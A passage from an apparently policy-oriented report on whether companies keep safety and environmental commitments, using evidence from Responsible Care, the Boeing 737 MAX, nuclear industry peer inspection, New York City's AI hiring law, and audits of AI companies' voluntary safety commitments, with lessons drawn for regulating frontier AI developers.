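Companies sometimes respond to both pressures at once by writing their own rules. The American chemical industry did this with Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that became a condition of membership in its trade association. Members ratified it in 1989, when the industry was trying to repair its reputation and avoid tighter regulation. In the program's first decade, the association had no explicit penalties for members that broke the codes.

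King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), and King summarised the work for the Environmental Law Institute. They used reported releases of 246 chemicals from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to the more toxic chemicals. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

Responsible Care members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they did not catch up. After 1990, other companies' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. Some statistical tests showed no significant difference between the two groups, so King advised caution about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement. There is stronger evidence that it failed to speed up that improvement.

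Dirty companies may have joined because they most needed the good name, in which case simply comparing members with non-members would make the programme look responsible for problems its members already had. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. To estimate the effect on one plant, it predicted membership from features of the same company's other plants, which affect membership but should not directly affect pollution at the plant in question.

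They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so members were roughly four years behind. The estimate assumes that a company's other plants are linked to pollution at the plant being studied only through membership. That could be wrong if, for example, the same careless head office runs them all.

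The same researchers got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69 percent, or roughly three accidents a year for every 100 plants.

The difference makes sense if companies keep the promises that serve their own interests. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran noted in a presentation of their work that industrial accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Toxic releases, by contrast, mostly harm people outside the industry. Voluntary AI commitments could follow the same pattern. Developers would have good reason to keep a promise to secure their model weights, which are among their most valuable assets, but less reason to keep a promise to test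 whether their models can help with biological weapons.

King argues in a summary that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual companies and punish those that cheat. Responsible Care began requiring independent certification of every member in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The certifiers are outsiders, but a member that chooses and pays its own certifier has the same leverage over it that factories in Gujarat had over their auditors.

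Researchers still disagree about whether voluntary programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some studies find large reductions in pollution, others find no effect, and others find that the programmes make things worse. The programmes differ, so who checks compliance and what happens to participants who cheat probably matter more than whether a programme is voluntary.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

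The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. This could encourage honest self-inspection, or it could let companies gain goodwill by reporting a minor violation.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that some self-policing is honest. Facilities that committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators reduced their scrutiny of these facilities. But the improvement came from facilities that already had clean records. They found no evidence that the commitment made any difference at facilities with a history of violations.

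Short and Toffel (2010) then studied what makes companies follow through, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, using data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. A facility was more likely to keep its commitment to self-regulate if regulators watched it and its competitors closely. It was less likely to if it had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had often broken the law before.

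Surveillance helps when threats do not, perhaps because a threatened company makes a promise to get rid of the threat, and has what it wanted as soon as the regulator accepts the promise. A company that volunteers is more likely to have its own reasons for improving, and regular inspections give staff who care about the issue an argument to use with their managers. Regulators may also threaten the companies they trust least, in which case part of the apparent harm from threats comes from the kind of company that receives them, even though the researchers accounted for past violations.

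Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional deterrence. Their results also show a problem with rewarding self-policing companies by inspecting them less often, since inspections help companies keep their promises.

This may be the most useful finding in this group of studies for frontier AI, because AI safety law relies so heavily on developers' own commitments. SB 53 provides for no routine inspections to see whether developers keep them. The Clean Air Act results suggest that regular checks would do more to make developers keep their commitments than extracting new promises after a scandal. They also suggest that checks would work best on developers that already take safety seriously, and that the others would need penalties.

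### What managers and staff say about their reasons

Interviews with people inside companies can also uncover causes that no outside data would show, such as an engineer who persuaded a manager to delay a product. They are much less reliable for measuring how strong a cause was. Managers may prefer to credit their values rather than their fear of a fine, and may not know what the company would have done otherwise. Kagan and colleagues also point out that the worst companies tend to refuse interviews.

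*Environmental Performance of Canadian Pulp and Paper Plants* reports that managers in the industry named government and the public as sources of pressure, and did not see financial or consumer markets as the most important source. This differs from Khanna and Anton's ranking, perhaps because pulp mills mostly sell to other businesses while many S&P 500 companies sell to the public. Managers may also notice an inspector more readily than a slightly higher cost of capital.

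Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers of electroplating and chemical facilities. A single fine, whether against their own company or another, influenced these managers much less than the cumulative effect of years of inspections and enforcement. Deterrence mattered far more to small and medium-sized companies than to large ones. Most of the chemical companies that cared about their reputation went well beyond what the law required.

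The importance of sustained enforcement fits the finding that surveillance makes companies keep their promises. It also suggests that the first few fines under a new AI law may have a limited effect, because developers have not yet had years of inspections to learn from.

Privacy is closer to AI, since many of the same companies face both issues and the harm often comes from how they design software. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. The officers described their work as protecting customers' trust and anticipating what customers would object to next, more than as obeying specific rules.

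Law had helped to create that attitude. The privacy officers pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without having banned each one in advance, so doing only the minimum was risky. They also pointed to state laws that made companies tell people when their data had leaked, which turned hidden failures into bad publicity. Regulation and market pressure therefore strengthened each other, and privacy officers gained influence inside their companies.

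Waldman reached a much less favorable conclusion by talking to different people. The interviews for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) included engineers and others who built the products, and showed that the privacy officers' broad ideas often failed to reach the design work. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) argues that companies respond to privacy law with policies, assessments and training records, which regulators and courts then accept as compliance. Edelman found the same pattern in employers' response to civil rights law.

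Both accounts could be accurate. A privacy officer can be sincere and influence the chief executive while an engineer at the same company ships a product without consulting anyone. Bamberger and Mulligan also chose recognised leaders, so their interviews are better evidence of what the best privacy offices hoped to do than of what the typical company did. A researcher who interviewed only the heads of AI safety teams could likewise mistake their intentions for what companies actually do.

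For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for putting AI ethics into practice. The workers described a gap between their companies' policies and what happened to products. Launch dates took priority over ethical concerns. Companies rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets, and ethical improvements were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff needed to make changes.

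The workers had to rely on persuasion, and raising a problem could put their careers at risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. The interviews can't show how common this is, and people frustrated with their employer may be more willing to talk. But the interviews do identify things an inspector could check, such as whether the safety team can stop a launch, whether anybody's bonus depends on safety, and how many people who raised concerns last year still work there.

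## Case histories from aviation and nuclear power

Boeing and the American nuclear utilities both work with technology that can kill hundreds of people at once, and both have faced inspectors, demanding customers and nervous investors. In both industries, the regulator left much of the checking to people who worked for the companies. Their histories show who knew about a danger, who could have stopped it, and what finally made a company change, though they can't isolate a cause the way random assignment can.

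### The 737 MAX and the staff who checked it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. At Boeing, selected employees check designs against the agency's rules on its behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. The fullest account of this arrangement is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its conclusions deserve some caution, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees in this role who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

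Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, and it wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. A well-informed customer gave the manufacturer a strong reason to avoid a safety measure.

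The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of the delegated employees knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

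In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might mean more certification work and training. A Boeing employee with authority delegated by the FAA agreed to the plan. In 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and, within hours, asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal didn't know about the redesign.

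In 2015, a delegated Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, another raised concerns about faulty readings, but colleagues discounted the warning and it never reached the FAA. Boeing had the expertise to see the danger, but the employees who raised these concerns depended on the company they were supposed to check, much like the auditors in Gujarat.

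Both Boeing and the FAA later suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, this was a severe case of means–ends decoupling, since the company followed the procedure and still produced a dangerous aircraft.

### Which steps changed the aircraft and the factory

A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and China, the EU and Canada had acted before it did.

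The grounding lasted 20 months and changed the design. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once in each event, and the FAA required the simulator training that Boeing had worked hard to avoid. The FAA also took over the final check on each new MAX, in which an inspector certifies that the aircraft is safe to fly.

Congress then tried to protect the delegated employees with a law that made it illegal to put undue pressure on them or give them conflicting work (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The law addresses the right problem, but the FAA would usually learn of the pressure only if an employee reported it.

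Prosecutors achieved less. In January 2021, they charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, then suspended the charge under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021), but only $243.6 million was a fine, while $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines. Boeing also promised a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud, but in May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce one.

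On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term was due to end, a panel that filled an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. This was a production fault that neither the redesign of MCAS nor an anti-fraud programme would have prevented.

The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls the cap unprecedented. The prices airlines pay are confidential, but if each MAX brings in $50 million, permission to build five more a month is worth $250 million in monthly revenue, slightly more than the criminal fine of 2021. A cap mostly delays revenue, since the airlines are still waiting for their aircraft, but the cost continues until inspectors are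 satisfied.

The cap didn't always limit production. Boeing had slowed its own lines, and a strike stopped them in the autumn of 2024, so production didn't return to 38 a month until the spring of 2025. The cap may have mattered most as a condition on growth. Boeing got permission to build 42 a month in October 2025, after a process that used safety guidelines and performance goals it had set with the FAA, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026, the FAA allowed 47. AviationPros reports that Boeing first tested its system at that rate and that FAA inspectors reviewed the production lines extensively.

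Some evidence suggests that Boeing changed its factory practice. Before the grounding, its main 737 plant, in Renton, was building 52 aircraft a month, and the company planned to raise that to 57. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg now thinks 57 is probably unsustainable there because of changes to safety and quality processes, according to AirlineGeeks' *Boeing CEO*. Giving up planned output for quality is a substantive measure, though an executive has obvious reasons to explain slower production that way.

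The return of the final safety checks to Boeing provides a better test. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, which let the agency compare the results. The FAA (2026) announced that after eight months inspectors had found similar production quality in both sets of weeks, and Boeing took over all the certificates on 20 July 2026. The comparison resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, except that Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and what they stood to gain. The two sets of checks could also have agreed because both missed the same defects.

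New designs have also faced closer scrutiny. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other critical systems, and had required design changes where necessary. Boeing (2026) says the larger 737-10 has an enhanced version of the sensor system that failed in both crashes.

Boeing's next goal for the 737 is 52 a month, which requires a new assembly line in Everett. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported on 23 November that the FAA had added the 737 to Everett's production certificate. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line or speed up production.

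The criminal case against Boeing has ended without a conviction. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, but a judge rejected the deal, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of independent monitor. Prosecutors then signed a new agreement in May 2025 and asked the court to drop the charge. Under that agreement, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, according to Fortune (2025), and would choose its own compliance consultant.

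The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed the criminal case against Boeing, although the judge agreed with victims' families that the new agreement did not secure enough accountability to keep passengers safe. The law did not let him refuse just because he disagreed with the prosecutors. The families lost again in March in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), which also confirmed that prosecutors could revive the charge if Boeing broke the new agreement. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court declined to reconsider in May.

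Boeing changed its aircraft and factories most when the FAA could stop it from flying, delivering or expanding. Apart from the money, the 2021 prosecution mainly produced a promise that Boeing didn't keep, though the safety spending in the 2025 agreement may still do some good.

### What investors and customers rewarded

Boeing's shares fell about 7 percent on the day of the Lion Air crash. Four months later, they closed at a record high, more than 20 percent above their price before the crash, while MCAS was still in every MAX. Investors apparently expected strong sales and treated the crash as an isolated accident.

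Boeing's shares fell 11 percent in the two trading days after the second crash, as countries began grounding the aircraft. They fell 8 percent on the first trading day after the door-plug failure and nearly 6 percent after the production cap was announced, but only about 1 percent the day after the 2021 fraud settlement. These are single events, and other news may have moved the shares on those days, but the pattern suggests that investors cared most about whether Boeing could build and deliver aircraft.

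Investors have rewarded Boeing's recovery modestly at best. By late May 2026, as the FAA was approving higher production, Boeing's shares had risen 3.31 percent for the year, compared with 9.86 percent for the S&P 500 (Miami Herald, 2026).

Shareholders also sued over safety. An earlier suit over the board's oversight of the MAX ended in a $237.5 million settlement, which directors' insurers paid. In a later suit, an appeals court ruled in July 2026 that shareholders who accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety could not proceed as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). In August, a Delaware court dismissed another suit, against directors and officers over the problems behind the door-plug failure, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

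Airlines had more reason than investors to care about safety, but few alternatives to Boeing. Only Airbus makes comparable aircraft in large numbers, and it has a waiting list of several years. Stephanie Pope, who runs Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told reporters in July 2026 that "demand is not our issue".

### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held up new operating licences for about a year, so utilities that had nothing to do with the accident suffered too. By the end of 1979, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant.

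Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, takes its title from the industry's view of its own position. A utility could run its reactors perfectly and still lose them if a careless company elsewhere had an accident and the public turned against nuclear power. American law also links the companies financially, by requiring every reactor owner in the country to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance. The maximum for all 94 reactors is about $15 billion.

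INPO sends teams to each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities. At Nine Mile Point in New York, 20 evaluators spent two weeks following workers on the job, according to IBEW Local 97 (2021), the workers' union. Their preliminary findings listed five strengths and two areas for improvement. Because they watch people work, such teams can notice gaps between written procedures and daily practice that someone who only reviewed documents would miss.

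INPO then grades the plant, with 1 as the best score. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's grades. The public didn't see the grades, but an executive with a bad one had to face the few dozen people whose opinion probably mattered most, all of whom had a stake in the problem.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the utilities own, insures plants against damage and long shutdowns. It requires membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. These evaluations solve a problem Shavell identified, that insurers often can't see how careful a company is. However, the policy covers the utility's own losses, so lower premiums reward it for protecting the plant. The public benefits mainly because damage to a reactor and danger to its neighbors tend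 to have the same causes.

All this happens under a regulator that can close a plant. The NRC keeps inspectors at each site and sorts reactors into five performance categories. A reactor in the fifth category has to shut down, as the American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* explains.

One of Rees's cases shows why that power matters. INPO had pressed Philadelphia Electric for years to fix poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In March 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its two top executives left the following year. Peer pressure helped to force them out only once the company was losing money every day and needed permission to restart the plant.

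### Has it worked?

American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and 92.7 percent in 2025, and none has had another meltdown. In the annual assessments that the American Nuclear Society describes, no reactor fell into the NRC's three worst categories. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, reports 20 years of improvement in worker safety, public safety and reliability.

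It is unclear how much credit INPO deserves for this. Every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they could for Responsible Care. The trade association also credits the NRC and the utilities' own safety culture, and Hausman's study suggests that changes of ownership may have helped. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), even INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams.

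INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors have also failed to recognise at least one serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid, which had been leaking for years, had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the cooling water.

Critics argue that a secretive body under industry control will protect the industry. INPO's members elect its board, which in 2007 consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. People who live near a plant can't look up its grade or press the company to improve it. The regulator may also become too close to INPO. The NRC and INPO jointly produced *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), an account of American nuclear safety for other governments.

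The usual defense of confidentiality is that workers and managers speak more freely when their admissions won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports from a campaign group that had sued for them, partly because the NRC might otherwise stop receiving them. The candor argument is persuasive for the details of an evaluation but weaker for a single overall grade. The union at Nine Mile Point has published its plant's grade, a 2, on its website, and this apparently hasn't prevented further evaluations.

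Industry control is also less dangerous when an accident at one member company would hurt the others. An INPO evaluator who is lenient exposes his or her own employer to the consequences of another Three Mile Island, whereas the harm from lenient auditing in Gujarat fell on people downstream. The engineer Jack Devanney makes almost the opposite complaint, that INPO is a "paperwork obsessed" monopoly that pursues safety without regard to cost. If he is right, the big utilities have not made INPO lax, but some of its demands may produce paperwork that adds little safety.

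### What frontier AI has and lacks

| Condition | Boeing before the crashes | American nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Boeing employees checked for the FAA, and some concerns stayed inside the company | Federal inspectors on site, plus visiting teams from other utilities | Mostly the developers' own tests and reports |
| Expertise | Concentrated in Boeing | Spread across utilities, INPO and the NRC | Concentrated in the developers |
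| Power to stop operations | Strong, but the FAA used it late | Strong, and the NRC has used it | The EU can order a model off its market; California's SB 53 relies on fines |
| Shared reputation | Weak, since Airbus could gain from Boeing's trouble | Strong | Uncertain |

The frontier AI industry has the expertise to staff a body like INPO, and few enough developers that their chief executives could all meet in one room. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023, shares research and good practice, but they did not set it up to inspect and grade members.

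Competition between AI companies would make inspections harder to arrange. In 1979, most American utilities had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing a visitor from another state how they ran a reactor. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic test a model could learn things worth billions of dollars. Permanent inspectors with no ties to any developer would reduce that problem, though their salaries would need to be high enough to attract people the developers also want to hire.

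AI systems also change faster than reactors. INPO can visit a plant every couple of years because the plant changes little in that time, but an AI developer may release several new models between visits. Evaluators would do better to examine the company's process for making release decisions, which changes more slowly than its models, and to watch staff at work before a launch.

Whether one AI developer's accident would hurt the others depends largely on governments. Customers who lose faith in one developer can move to a rival within days, so an ordinary failure may help the others. A catastrophe might lead governments to restrict all frontier models, which would give every developer a reason to worry about the least careful one. But that reason is weak as long as executives doubt that governments would act, or expect to be far ahead by then. A shared liability pool like the nuclear industry's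 would make it more certain that one developer's accident hurts the rest, and it would give insurers a reason to demand honest safety grades.

The greatest difference is the power to stop operations. The FAA's production cap relied on a number that inspectors could count and that Boeing badly wanted to raise. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer offer a new model to a limited group of customers, then allow wider release only after inspectors had checked its safeguards. Without such a power, a grading body for AI would have little recourse when a developer ignored a bad grade, as Philadelphia Electric did until the NRC closed its Peach Bottom plant.

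## Audits of whether companies follow AI rules and promises

Most of the people who check on AI companies work from outside, unlike the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. These outsiders are academics, campaigners and, in New York, a state auditor. They compare what a company had to do, or said it would do, with what they can find in public.

### A hiring law that few employers visibly followed

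Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 bars them from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

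The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under federal law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing the number. The law therefore relied heavily on a kind of market pressure, since applicants who saw bad results could apply elsewhere.

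In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for these documents in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as an applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit, or about 5 percent.

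The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent and gives an interview and a work sample 30 percent each. If the employer changes the weights to a third each, the law no longer applies, even though the software is the same.

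Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and outsiders can't see the weights. An employer with no posted audit might be breaking the law, might use no such software, or might have concluded that its software isn't covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an observer can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

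One of the others said that, to comply, it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. This was a substantive measure, possibly the most substantive in the study, but from outside it looked the same as ignoring the law.

The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

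Employers had a financial reason to hide bad results, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client that publishing a bad audit was riskier than breaking the law by withholding it.

### What the city's inspectors missed

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

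The way the city chose companies may have been a bigger problem than the quality of its reviews. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. An employer could therefore avoid a review by publishing nothing.

Otherwise, the city mostly waited for complaints and received few. When state auditors tested the city's hotline, 75 percent of their calls went to the wrong place, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

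The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. However, a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most callers can't get through. The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that state auditors had found.

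The city has since become more aggressive about enforcement in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, has run the agency for ten months with more money, more staff and a new data-analysis division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities, and the law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Repeating the 2023 count after a few real penalties would be a good test of whether the law had lacked enforcement.

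### Promises to the White House

Local Law 144 had fines, but the eight promises that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 carried no penalty. The promises covered matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its documents showed it had done what the question asked.

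The average score was 53 percent.

| Company | Share of points earned |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50–60% |
| Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37–43% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies did worst on securing their model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three available points each. The next-lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies averaged about 53 percent on sharing information about risks, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

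A company that scored zero for security may still have weights that are hard to steal. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to describe how, and some secrecy is sensible. Earlier evidence from the chemical industry suggested that companies keep promises that protect their own property, so actual security could well be better than the scores. But the three leaders published something about their security, which makes total silence from other companies harder to excuse.

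High scores can mislead too. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made images and audio, at 92 percent, partly because those that make neither passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do. Such reports also advertise the models, and Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly rewards this reporting.

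The question closest to substantive safety work was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, which required showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

The study can't show whether the promises changed the companies' conduct, because nobody scored them before they signed. The first seven to sign averaged 69 percent, and the next eight averaged about 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, in which case signing would reflect good practice rather than cause it.

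The White House study gave points for publishing things that mostly make a company look good, while New York asked employers to publish numbers that could help someone sue them. The gap between the study's 53 percent and the 5 percent of New York employers that posted an audit is therefore also not evidence that promises work better than laws.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 12 companies that had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 had not. METR found that all 12 frameworks described safeguards for releasing a model, and nine specified when the company would hold a release back. A dangerous model can pass tests that don't bring out its full abilities,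 and seven of the frameworks included plans to bring them out.

### What the transparency and safety indexes found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is one of two regular indexes that track AI companies. It scores how much companies disclose about topics such as training data, risks and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

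Companies probably did become more secretive, but the fall in scores exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several of its 100 indicators harder to meet and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI.

The 13 companies fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15 points (Stanford University, 2025). IBM came first, although it had scored zero for the security of its model weights in the White House study. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, neither customers nor regulators were putting much pressure on companies to be transparent in 2025.

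The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring what companies do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades, those from winter 2025, and the grades for three of the six subject areas.

| Company | Overall | Winter 2025 | Information sharing | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
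|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | D | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | D- | F | F |

No company got a better grade for assessing risks than for sharing information. The companies may be better at sharing information, or the experts may have graded risk assessment more harshly.

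Some of the experts' criticisms are about companies complying only on paper. Meta's written whistleblower policy was reasonable, for example, but the panel thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. At OpenAI, leaders could overrule the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. The panel found that xAI had no procedure linking a failed test to a decision about release.

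These are judgments by people with a point of view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, so the panel knew less about the other four. Mistral, which did not answer, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their weights openly and leave customers to add the safety controls they need. That may explain part of Mistral's grade, but not its lack of a full safety framework.

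Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and noted that far more of them now take part than at first. Filling in a survey takes little effort, so a changed release decision would be better evidence that the index matters.

### When a release does not match the framework

A company's safety framework is easiest to test when the company releases a model that seems to fall under one of the framework's rules. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several such cases from the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies.

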